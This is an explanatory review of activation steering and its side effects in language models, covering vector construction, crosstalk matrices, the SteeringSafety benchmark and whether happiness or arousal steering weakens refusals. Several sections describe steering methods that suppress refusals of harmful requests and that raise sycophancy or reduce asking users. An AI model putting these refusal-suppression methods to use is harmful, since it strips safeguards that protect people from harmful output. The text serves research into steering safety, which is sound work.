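# Crosstalk when steering language models along emotion, honesty or morality directions

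## What is steering, and what counts as crosstalk?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state as it produces text. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers have built steering vectors for happiness, honesty, moral norms, personality traits and many other concepts. A vector built for one concept often changes behaviour tied to another, an effect called crosstalk. For example, steering towards happiness can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

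### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model used in several steering experiments). Each layer computes a result from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from input to output that the layers read from and write to. The numbers at any point on that path are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

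The model's activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole passage. Many methods for computing steering vectors use those activations.

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the somewhat contested idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In older word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". Superposition is the related idea that a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vectors. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular and some will overlap, which gives some reason to expect crosstalk.

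### From two sentences to a steering vector

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, make an emotion vector from pairs of short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They run both sentences through the model, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the happy sentence and (1, 2) for the sad one. The difference is (2, −1). Whatever the sentences share, such as being about a person, tends to cancel. A single pair still carries accidents of its own, so Zeng and colleagues average over 100 of them:

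v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the happy and sad member of pair i, and N is the number of pairs. They then rescale v to length 1. To steer, they add it back at chosen layers while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Positive values push the text towards happiness and negative values towards sadness. If α is too large in either direction, the text becomes incoherent.

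Values of α can't be compared directly across papers, because papers scale the vector differently. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the vector by a factor that evens out differences between layers, and its usable strengths for Gemma-3-4B lie between about 0.008 and 0.06 in either direction. With the same scaling, the usable strengths for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B are 0.3 to 0.8. Other experimenters have used strengths of 50 to 150 on Gemma-3-4B.

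It is still unclear why such a crude operation works. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that steering changes the prior probability of a concept, while examples in a prompt supply evidence for it. The two influences add up in log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the concept is to be present than absent. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, so increasing α may have little effect at first and then change the behaviour suddenly. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out answer probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B across five persona datasets. If side effects follow the same pattern, an experiment at a single strength can miss crosstalk that would appear at a slightly higher one.

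Steering along emotion, honesty and morality directions goes back to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They distinguished between reading a concept from a model's activations and using it to control the model. For reading, they mostly took the main axis of variation among the differences between paired activations, whereas the recipe above averages those differences. For control, they either added the resulting vector or projected it out, deleting whatever part of the activation lies along it. They also warned that a direction that works well for reading may not work for control.

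### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

Some directions come from a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a concept from activations without changing them. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and the weights together form a direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual checks. Experimenters give the probe randomly assigned labels to see how much it can memorise, or delete the direction from the activations to see whether the model's performance drops.

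A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming a concept first. It is a separate, shallow network that rebuilds each activation from a very long list of features, only a few of them active at once. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), its training objective rewards both accurate rebuilding and sparsity. Each feature contributes its own direction to the rebuilt activation. To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen hold one feature at a chosen value and leave the others unchanged. Someone has to work out afterwards what the feature stands for, and the results of steering depend heavily on that step. When Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using human-tagged data, steering worked far better than earlier tests had suggested, though plain prompting still worked better.

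### Angles, projections and behaviour

The usual measure of overlap between two directions is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

If a happiness direction is (1, 0) and a compliance direction is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. Adding 2 units of happiness changes the activation by (2, 0), which raises its projection on the compliance direction (how far it reaches along that direction) by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Orthogonalising removes this overlap by subtracting 0.6 times the compliance direction from the happiness direction. This leaves (0.64, −0.48), and adding any amount of that vector does not change the projection on compliance.

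These calculations apply only at the layer where the steering vector is added. A changed projection there may not change behaviour, because its effect depends on the later layers. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found an example of this in Gemma 3 4B. They looked for a direction that separates "paper" gains and losses, which are still open, from "realised" ones, which are already settled, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. A direction built from 756 matched pairs of prompts distinguished the two on new prompts, but steering along it on 648 betting and investment prompts hardly changed the model's choices. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength, and the small average changes were upwards whichever way they steered.

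The cosine between two directions is at most a reason to suspect crosstalk, and it has predicted measured side effects poorly. Crosstalk has to be measured in what the model writes or chooses.

### Measuring crosstalk

Ong and colleagues measure crosstalk by steering along the direction for one behaviour, the steered behaviour, at five strengths and drawing four answers to each prompt at each strength. A second language model, acting as judge, scores every answer on 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fit a straight line to each behaviour's scores against steering strength. The slope for the steered behaviour, averaged across prompts, is the self-effect. The average slope for any other behaviour, the measured behaviour, is a cross-effect. A cross-effect counts as crosstalk if it is too large and consistent to attribute to chance, whether it amplifies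 or suppresses the measured behaviour.

Two conditions must hold for this definition to be useful. First, the vector must change the behaviour it is meant to steer in the intended way; otherwise it is unclear what the experimenter steered. Ong and colleagues don't use a vector as a source if it fails this test. Of their 67 behaviours, 52 passed on each of two Gemma models and 47 on Qwen2.5-7B. Second, the prompts must give the measured behaviour a chance to appear. A request for a poem about spring doesn't test refusal, so they use six sets of prompts, ranging from coding tasks to borderline harmful requests.

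### Damaged text, confused judges and mixed vectors

Scores can shift together for reasons that have little to do with how the model connects two concepts. The most obvious is that a strong enough push in any direction degrades the text, and a model that rambles will also refuse less clearly and get more facts wrong. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that coherence averaged 49.3 across their steering trials, against about 88 when they asked for the same traits in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that at the strength where their concepts showed most clearly in text, fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its normal level. Steering can also damage numeric answers. When Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers, steered models sometimes gave one or several, which makes any figure parsed from the answer suspect.

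A random-vector control helps expose this. The experimenter steers with a random vector the same size as the concept vector and measures how much the scores move. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random vectors shifted scores by about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the normal strength, while the smallest effect their design can detect is 0.10 to 0.12. A random vector could still damage the text less than a concept vector of the same size, so the experimenter also has to check coherence. Ong and colleagues cap the strength where the text becomes too repetitive or where its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the unsteered model predicts it, rises more than 20% above normal.

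Crosstalk that comes from the judge confusing two traits is harder to see. A grader may rate a warm answer as flattering even when it concedes nothing, and a warmth vector will then appear to raise sycophancy. Educational testers use the term halo for the general problem of an overall impression affecting scores that should be separate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in language models that grade student essays and found no credible evidence that it exceeds that of trained human raters. Asking for each score in a separate call halved the models' halo. The text around a question can also affect the verdict. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B graded medical conversations against checklists, once item by item and once with all items together, and its verdicts matched in full for only 36% of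 the conversations. Repeated runs of the same test agreed almost perfectly, so chance does not explain the gap. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges also tend to give similar scores on every dimension, even when an answer is plainly weaker on some.

Ong and colleagues therefore graded each behaviour in a separate pass and had a judge from another model family rescore part of the material. The two judges ranked answers very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect quirks of a single model, but both judges could still confuse the same traits. Human ratings would be stronger evidence, but those available are limited. One author graded samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, though working from ratings drafted by a language model, and agreement reached the preset standard on only four. Scoring unsteered answers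 is another useful check, since a judge that confuses two traits will presumably do so there too.

The last possible source of crosstalk is the vector itself. A difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of examples, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the things that often differ along with the concept. If the happy examples are also more compliant, the "happiness" vector is partly a compliance vector, so steering with it should weaken refusals. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of flaw by drawing about 90% of their examples from a single topic. One standard kind of vector then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, and its steering score was 46% lower than that of a vector from balanced examples. Removing the topic direction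 restored the score.

The remedy is to use matched examples, which differ only in the concept, but the matching has to cover even details such as which letter marks an answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built moral-norm vectors from multiple-choice items about taboo, normal and expected behaviour. They matched the situations carefully but always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they reassigned the letters and steered with the same vectors. Under one reassignment, steering still moved the model's preference by 3.00 points (in log-likelihood) towards the letter that used to carry the target label, and by 0.33 points away from the label itself. Much of the apparent moral direction was therefore a preference for a letter. On another moral dataset, the effect did follow the meaning, so the problem does not always occur. Tan,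 Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already guarded against it in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by randomising which letter marks the positive answer.

The line between a mixed vector and real crosstalk is not perfectly sharp. If a model has learned from its training text that cheerful speakers are usually compliant, even carefully matched examples could yield a happiness direction that partly points towards compliance. Better examples would not remove that overlap, because it comes from what the model learned. The overlap is therefore real crosstalk, and matched examples let an experimenter distinguish it from an accident of the dataset.

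## How common is crosstalk when many behaviours are measured at once?

Crosstalk is common, at least among an AI assistant's everyday behaviours. Ong and colleagues steered three open models along dozens of directions and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, though most of these effects were modest. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tried fewer steering targets but more steering methods, and found that the side effects depend heavily on the model and the method.

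Most of the 67 behaviours concern style or working habits, such as using analogies, adding tests to code, or showing initiative (offering unrequested suggestions). Empathy, strictness of refusal and disclosure of uncertainty come closest to emotion, morality and honesty, but no vector represents an emotion such as happiness. The study therefore gives a base rate for crosstalk in general, and the rate for emotion or honesty directions could differ.

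### How one cell of the matrix is computed

Ong and colleagues arrange their results in a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a measured behaviour, and the cell where they meet holds the effect of the first on the second. Each prompt contributes one slope, from the line fitted to the scores of its 20 answers:

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here ᾱ is the average of the steering strengths α, s is the judge's score for the measured behaviour, and the sums run over the 20 answers. Suppose we use only three strengths, and empathy scores 1.8 at −0.02, 2.0 without steering and 2.3 at 0.02. The slope is 0.01 / 0.0008 = 12.5 points per unit of strength. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a change of half a point across the range.

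Each cell is the average slope over 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets. All 67 vectors went through this procedure, including those that later failed to steer their intended behaviour. This produced about 128,000 answers and more than eight million scores per model.

To test whether an effect is consistent across the 96 slopes, Ong and colleagues divide the average slope by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary with a different draw of prompts. Because they run thousands of these tests, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the flagged effects below 5%.

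Trait scores do not always follow a straight line as steering strength increases. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another write-up of their study of 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak (2025) found that a trait typically grows stronger at first, peaks at a low or moderate strength and then fades as the text becomes incoherent. A line fitted across the whole range could be flat, or even slope downwards, for a vector that works well. Ong and colleagues reduce this risk by using only strengths that leave the text coherent. Even at those strengths, the scores departed detectably from a straight line in 12 to 23% of the prompt-level fits, compared with 5% expected by chance, though allowing for a curve improved the fit only slightly.

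### How many pairs, and how large the effects

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable steering vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant pairs | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median change among significant pairs | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant pairs that change by more than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. Large effects were much rarer than significant ones. The behaviour moved by more than half a point on the judge's scale in only about 2% of all tested pairs of vector and behaviour on Gemma-3-4B, and in about 11% on the other two models. Effect sizes are hard to compare between models because each model tolerates a different range of steering strengths.

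These effects are far larger than those of random vectors, but the control covered only six cells of the matrix and used a single random draw. Repeating the control for whole rows with many random vectors would show how much the result varies.

Some vectors affect many more behaviours than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. Some behaviours also shift easily whatever is steered. The behaviour being measured accounts for 34 to 49% of the variation in the size of the effects, while the behaviour being steered accounts for 5 to 15%.

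The largest effect on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point rise in initiative, caused by a vector for explaining the policy behind a refusal. A vector for securing code against attack raised initiative by 0.92, and one for minimal answers lowered it by 0.90. The last result is to be expected, since a model that answers only what was asked can't also volunteer suggestions. Pairs of behaviours that almost never score high together in unsteered text make up about 12 to 17% of the significant effects, roughly their share of all pairs, so such near-opposites don't explain the overall count.

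### Elaboration against terseness

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Vectors that raise initiative also tend to raise the use of examples and step-by-step teaching, and to lower punchiness and minimal answers. Other vectors do the reverse. If this pattern explained all of the variance, every row of the matrix would be the same list of numbers multiplied by a different factor.

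Ong and colleagues also estimate how many separate patterns the matrix contains. They use the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴

where σₖ² is the amount of variation that pattern k carries. Ten equally strong patterns would give a ratio of 10, and a single pattern would give 1. After putting all measured behaviours on a common scale, they obtain 4.6 to 4.9. Shuffled versions of the same matrices give 23 to 26. So the hundreds of side effects come largely from a handful of shared patterns.

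Steering can make answers longer, and the judge may reward length, but length alone explains at most 19% of the variance in the effects. The vectors that follow the pattern most strongly are also those that change length the most, with a correlation of about 0.93. Yet when Ong and colleagues adjusted every score for the length of the answer, the pattern's share of the variance rose to between 71 and 76%. The judge also does not seem to treat all 67 behaviours as one quality, because the strongest pattern in its scores for unsteered answers explains only 9 to 10% of the variance. Steering therefore seems to change how much the model elaborates, which changes many behaviours. An experimenter who finds that one vector affects one other behaviour should check whether the model has simply become more or less forthcoming.

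For roughly half of the significant effects, more than half of the effect lies outside this pattern. At least 80% of all the significant effects keep their sign when the pattern is removed. What is left of the effects is small, though, with a median of 0.08 points on Gemma-3-4B and 0.13 to 0.14 on the other two models. Many are too close to the design's detection limit to confirm individually.

In the Gemma models, the main pattern of crosstalk, elaboration, accounts for 41 to 43% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% for all significant effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, it accounts for 60% of the squared effects on the safety behaviours. A vector that changes refusals in one model by making it more talkative may therefore change them in another for a different reason.

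### How far to trust the judge

All three matrices use scores from one judge, Gemma-4-31B, which belongs to the same family as two of the steered models. The second judge agreed closely with it, which makes a bias towards Gemma's own style less likely, but both judges could still be measuring something other than the labelled behaviours.

The human check gives only weak support for the judge's scores on several behaviours that matter most here. Across the 15 behaviours checked, the correlation between the judge and the human rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. Only detecting harmful intent, empathy, writing simply for beginners and using analogies reached the required 0.70. Initiative, example-giving and step-by-step teaching fell short, although they feature in the strongest effects and help define the main pattern. These correlations are imprecise because each rests on only 20 answers. Still,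 it is safer to conclude that the judge's initiative score rises by a point than that people would see a model with much more initiative.

The scores are at least repeatable. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, and the 100 largest effects in each half almost always had the same sign in the other. Differences in the same effect between prompt sets, such as coding and emotional support, were less repeatable, with a correlation of only 0.28 between halves on Gemma-3-4B. The matrix is therefore better evidence of a pair's average effect than of which kinds of prompt produce it.

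*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that did not use judges. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as it worked on 50 agent tasks, and counted its web searches, code runs and questions to the user. Yap trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and converted them into five steering vectors, for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Although the vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, all five made the model less likely to ask the user anything, and none had its largest effect on its own trait.

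Three of the vectors, for autonomy, tool use and deference, also made the model use its other tools more, by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations. Tool use was counted directly, so a judge confusing one trait with another cannot explain the increases. Yap concludes that the five traits share one underlying disposition to act instead of asking.

The evidence is weaker for the other two vectors, persistence and risk calibration, even though they had the largest effects on autonomy (1.29 standard deviations each). Yap counted a model as autonomous whenever it asked the user nothing, even if it did nothing at all, and both vectors mainly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. At the best setting for risk calibration, the model called no tool in 70% of the tasks, compared with 38% without steering, so much of the apparent autonomy may be inactivity. The vectors for deference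 and persistence also lowered the traits they were meant to raise, which would have disqualified them under Ong and colleagues' rules. The overall result is suggestive, but it comes from only one model.

### SteeringSafety: five methods on safety tests

SteeringSafety, earlier called SteeringControl, measures how steering one part of a model's safety behaviour affects the rest. Siu and colleagues mainly test Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 18 datasets. They steer towards three goals: suppressing refusals, reducing hallucination and reducing bias. Hallucination covers contradicting a supplied passage and inventing facts, while bias covers giving stereotyped answers and openly agreeing with toxic statements.

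They compare five methods:

- Difference-in-Means (DIM) finds a direction by subtracting averages, then deletes that component from the activations throughout the model.
- Affine Concept Editing (ACE) uses the same kind of direction but resets the component to its average level in the negative examples.
- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) subtracts averages from prompts recast as multiple-choice questions, and adds the result to the tokens after the user's instruction.
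- Principal Component Analysis (PCA) adds the main axis of variation among the example activations.
- Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) adds the main axis of the differences between randomly paired examples, at several layers.

DIM and ACE, the most effective methods for suppressing refusals, delete or reset a direction, while the other methods add one. For each method, model and goal, Siu and colleagues try different layers and, where relevant, different strengths. They discard any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, then keep the one that steers best on a validation set.

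They call crosstalk entanglement and score it as

Entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the steered category. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, entanglement is 10, although the average change is zero. Squaring also gives large changes extra weight: one change of 14 points and one of zero give nearly the same result.

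These are the average figures in percentage points:

| Measured category | Suppressing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | (steered) | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | (steered) |
| Refusal | (steered) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

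Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring the developer's products, posing as human-like and trying to keep the user talking. It worsened most when refusals were suppressed, and the largest single drop was 76%. Normative judgement normally covers political views and commonsense morality, but these figures include only commonsense morality because neither a left nor a right political shift counts as better.

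Of 990 crosstalk effects, 515 made the model worse, 343 made it better and 132 were zero. The harmful effects were also larger, so they account for 84.3% of the sum of squared effects. Unexpectedly, suppressing refusals mostly improved epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and distorting a user's text.

The largest figures are for the social behaviours, which are also the least certain measurements. GPT-4o judges these behaviours on about 110 prompts each, and its agreement with human raters in earlier work was a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Siu and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.92 for the refusal judge and 0.86 for the hallucination judge. They advise reading the social results as trends. They also cut written answers off after 64 tokens, which could hide a later correction or refusal.

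Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2% for every model and goal. The tests were multiple-choice science questions that the model had to answer immediately, so they do not show whether steering would disrupt a long chain of reasoning. The answer format can't fully explain the small effect, because the morality test also required an immediate choice and its scores changed much more. The filter on ordinary instructions may also have limited the effect on reasoning. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled when the goal was to suppress refusals or reduce hallucination.

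### Why the combination matters

The averages hide large differences between models. Suppressing refusals made Llama-3.1-8B much more biased and less moral, but barely changed either trait in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering against contradictions of a supplied passage moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The scoring method also matters for the political results, because Llama gave no valid choice on 67% of the questions across the standard experiments. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two options instead of reading the answers.

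Side effects also depend on the steering method, even within one model. Siu and colleagues used both PCA and CAA to make Llama invent fewer facts. The model contradicted supplied passages less often with PCA but more often with CAA. A claim such as "steering against hallucination increases bias" is therefore incomplete without the model and the method.

Some of this variation arises because many of the vectors hardly worked. On Qwen2.5-7B, DIM suppressed refusals on about 78% of the validation prompts and ACE on 61%, while CAA, PCA and LAT each did so on less than 4%. A vector that fails to steer its target behaviour will often have little effect on others too. The averages in the table include these failures, so they probably understate the crosstalk from methods that work.

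Siu and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. For suppressing refusals, ACE scores between 6.0 and 9.7 on the three models, while CAA scores between 0 and 0.9. No method scores highest in every case. LAT does best on bias in Gemma and Qwen, at 7.1 and 8.4, but scores only 1.4 in Llama. A method that steers weakly can still get a high ratio if it affects other behaviours even less.

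Conditional steering, which applies the intervention only to prompts that resemble the intended ones, usually improved the balance between the intended effect and side effects, but it did not always prevent crosstalk. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama from contradicting supplied passages, the model still became more biased and less moral, and complied with some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

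### What the two designs can and cannot show

The cross-effect matrix is more useful for studying how side effects are structured. Most behaviours appear as both rows and columns, so Ong and colleagues can compare the effect of A on B with that of B on A. For some pairs, the two effects have opposite signs. The researchers also find that many side effects share a pattern, and that an effect grows with steering strength. But they build every vector in the same way and add it at one layer per model, so their results cannot show how much crosstalk a different method would cause.

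SteeringSafety varies the steering method, and many of its tests have answer keys, so a drop in those scores cannot come from a judge letting its impression of one trait affect its rating of another. However, it covers few steering goals. For example, it shows that suppressing refusals raises sycophancy, but not whether steering towards sycophancy would weaken refusals. It also runs each combination at only one selected setting, so it can't show whether a side effect grows steadily or appears suddenly at high strength.

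These effect sizes can't be converted into each other. A quarter-point shift on a judge's scale is a slight change in manner across many answers, while a shift of 10 percentage points on a morality test means that one answer in ten has changed from right to wrong or back. Even the share of affected pairs depends on which behaviours the researchers chose to list. A list with more varieties of elaboration would probably show more crosstalk than a list of unrelated skills.

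## Does steering towards happiness make a model comply with harmful requests?

In one 2023 experiment, a model that had refused every harmful request refused none when steered towards happiness. Nobody appears to have directly replicated this on a newer model. In the closest later test, adding a joy vector made the model refuse more often.

### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 brief scenarios, each meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. One disgust scenario was "Finding a worm in your apple." They put each scenario into a template that asks the model to consider a particular emotion, and recorded the activations at the last token. As in most of their experiments, they then took the main axis of variation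 among the differences between paired activations. This method doesn't determine which direction along the axis is happier, so they used the scenarios' labels to decide.

The researchers steered the model by adding an emotion's vector at layers where that vector had identified the emotion well. The model complied with 0% of 500 harmful instructions without steering, 0% with sadness added and 100% with happiness added.

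The paper also includes a sample exchange in which the happier model responds to a violent request with gushing enthusiasm. That exchange is only an illustration, whereas the 100% rate was measured. But the paper gives neither the steering strength nor the test for compliance. If any reply without a refusal phrase counted as compliance, cheerful nonsense would have counted too. The results cover only two of the six emotions. The experiment also has no random-vector control, although Zou and colleagues used one elsewhere in the paper, when they steered a model away from reciting memorised quotations.

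They connected the result to psychology experiments in which people in a good mood comply more readily, and suggested that a model trained on human text may learn the same tendency. Their experiment doesn't test that idea against simpler explanations.

### Later tests on newer models

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for six emotions. Each vector was a difference of means between texts that people had labelled with that emotion and neutral texts. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the unsteered model refused 86.5% of the time. Every emotion raised that figure:

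| Strength | Joy | Excitement | Fear | Sadness | Anger | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| 0.20 | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.30 | 95.5% | 93.8% | 92.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

This contradicts any general rule that happiness weakens refusal, but it does not exactly repeat the 2023 test. Zou and colleagues used only emotional scenarios, so subtracting one from another would tend to cancel whatever emotional texts have in common. Sun and colleagues subtracted neutral text, which leaves that common part in all six vectors. If emotional language in general makes Llama more cautious, joy and anger would both raise refusals, as they did. *EmoRSS* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, finding that emotional wording makes models, including Llama-3.1-8B, refuse more harmless requests.

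Sun and colleagues also removed the common part, by subtracting the average of their emotion vectors. From what remained they built one axis for valence and another for arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Steering towards positive valence reduced refusals on XSTest from 8% to 2%, and steering towards negative valence raised them to 55%. But they use XSTest to measure needless refusals of safe requests, and valence had less consistent effects on their other benchmarks, including HarmBench.

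Arousal had a much clearer effect. Raising it to a strength of 0.30 cut refusals on HarmBench from 86.5% to 59.5%. At 0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but between 29% and 71% of the arousal-steered answers were degenerate text, which means much of the drop was probably not compliance. The evidence from Qwen3-14B is clearer because refusals fell from 89.5% to 67.0% while only 0.5% of the answers were degenerate.

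Arousal may therefore explain part of the 2023 result. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama to rate the arousal of emotion words from −1 to 1, it gave joy 0.87 and sadness −0.60. Joy and sadness, the two emotions in Zou and colleagues' table, so differ in arousal as well as pleasantness. Including anger, which is unpleasant but high in arousal, would have helped to separate the effects of arousal and pleasantness.

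*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) is closer to the original finding. Steering valence down from neutral reduced the probability of unsafe output by 52.7%, and steering arousal down reduced it by 21.7%. This does not show that making a model happier than neutral increases unsafe output.

### Does happiness overlap with agreement?

One explanation for the 2023 result is that the happiness direction partly points towards agreeing with people. The examples used to find the direction probably didn't cause this overlap, because they describe events, such as hearing a street musician play a favourite song, and the samples in the paper contain no requests to accept or refuse. The model could still have learned to associate happiness with agreement during training.

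*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It finds that two small models with opposite tendencies to comply arrange emotions in nearly the same way. The distances between emotion vectors in one model have a correlation of 0.81 with those in the other, so the difference in compliance must arise elsewhere. However, the comparison covers only how emotions relate to one another, and a happiness vector could still overlap with agreement in one or both models.

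A more direct test is to split a positive-emotion vector into a part that lies along the compliance direction and a part that doesn't, then steer with each. *The Geometry of Yes* describes this experiment for sycophancy in two larger models, where the emotional part kept its effect without the compliance part. Nobody seems to have tried this with happiness and refusals of harmful requests, which may work differently. Steering towards happiness might also weaken refusals because the vector overlaps with the model's refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that such overlap correlates with lost refusals across a range of steering vectors.

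### Does a cheerful opening commit the model to answering?

Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole answer y to a request x splits into two factors after the first k tokens:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(the rest | x, first k tokens)

If safety training mostly affects the first factor, a vector that changes the opening words can change the whole answer. A model will usually refuse after opening with an apology, but it may help after opening with delight. The sample exchange from 2023 fits this account, since the model opens its happy reply by saying it is thrilled to assist.

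Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that steering with vectors unrelated to emotion can make models comply with harmful requests. They built a compliance vector from harmless instructions paired with compliant and refusing openings, and a JSON vector from questions with and without a request to answer in JSON, a data format. Both had their intended effects but also weakened refusals of plain harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The abstract of the paper's later conference version extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

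Xiong and colleagues then measured how much steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities at each position in an answer. The shift was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then levelled off. The early-words explanation predicts this pattern, but it is to be expected from these two vectors anyway, because one was built from openings and the other steers towards JSON answers, which have to start differently from ordinary ones. They also didn't test random vectors, which might produce the same early peak.

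They also suggest a second mechanism, in which steering may cause the model to represent a harmful request as harmless before it writes anything. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at one late layer, about 60% of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under either vector. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage means little on its own. If this explanation is right, the opening changes because the model has already represented the request as harmless.

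Sun and colleagues tested the role of particular words more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, 83.4% of refusals begin with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers. They picked 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying and froze the model's scores for them at their values for the first position in the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. Refusal evidently depends on those words, but this may only reflect how refusals are phrased, since a model is unlikely to write "I can't" when its score for "can't" is stuck at a low value.

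They also conclude that steering works through these words, because freezing them cut refusals under calming arousal steering from 90.0% to 44.0%. But steering still raised the refusal rate when the words were frozen, by 18 points (from 26.0% to 44.0%), compared with 3.5 points when they were free (from 86.5% to 90.0%). The gap may be larger because the frozen scores had been recorded under steering, but in that case the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from any other way steering affects refusals.

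A simple test would be to add the happiness vector only after the model has written its first sentence. If the model still refused harmful requests, steering probably causes compliance by changing that first sentence. No one appears to have published this test.

### Is refusal simply fragile?

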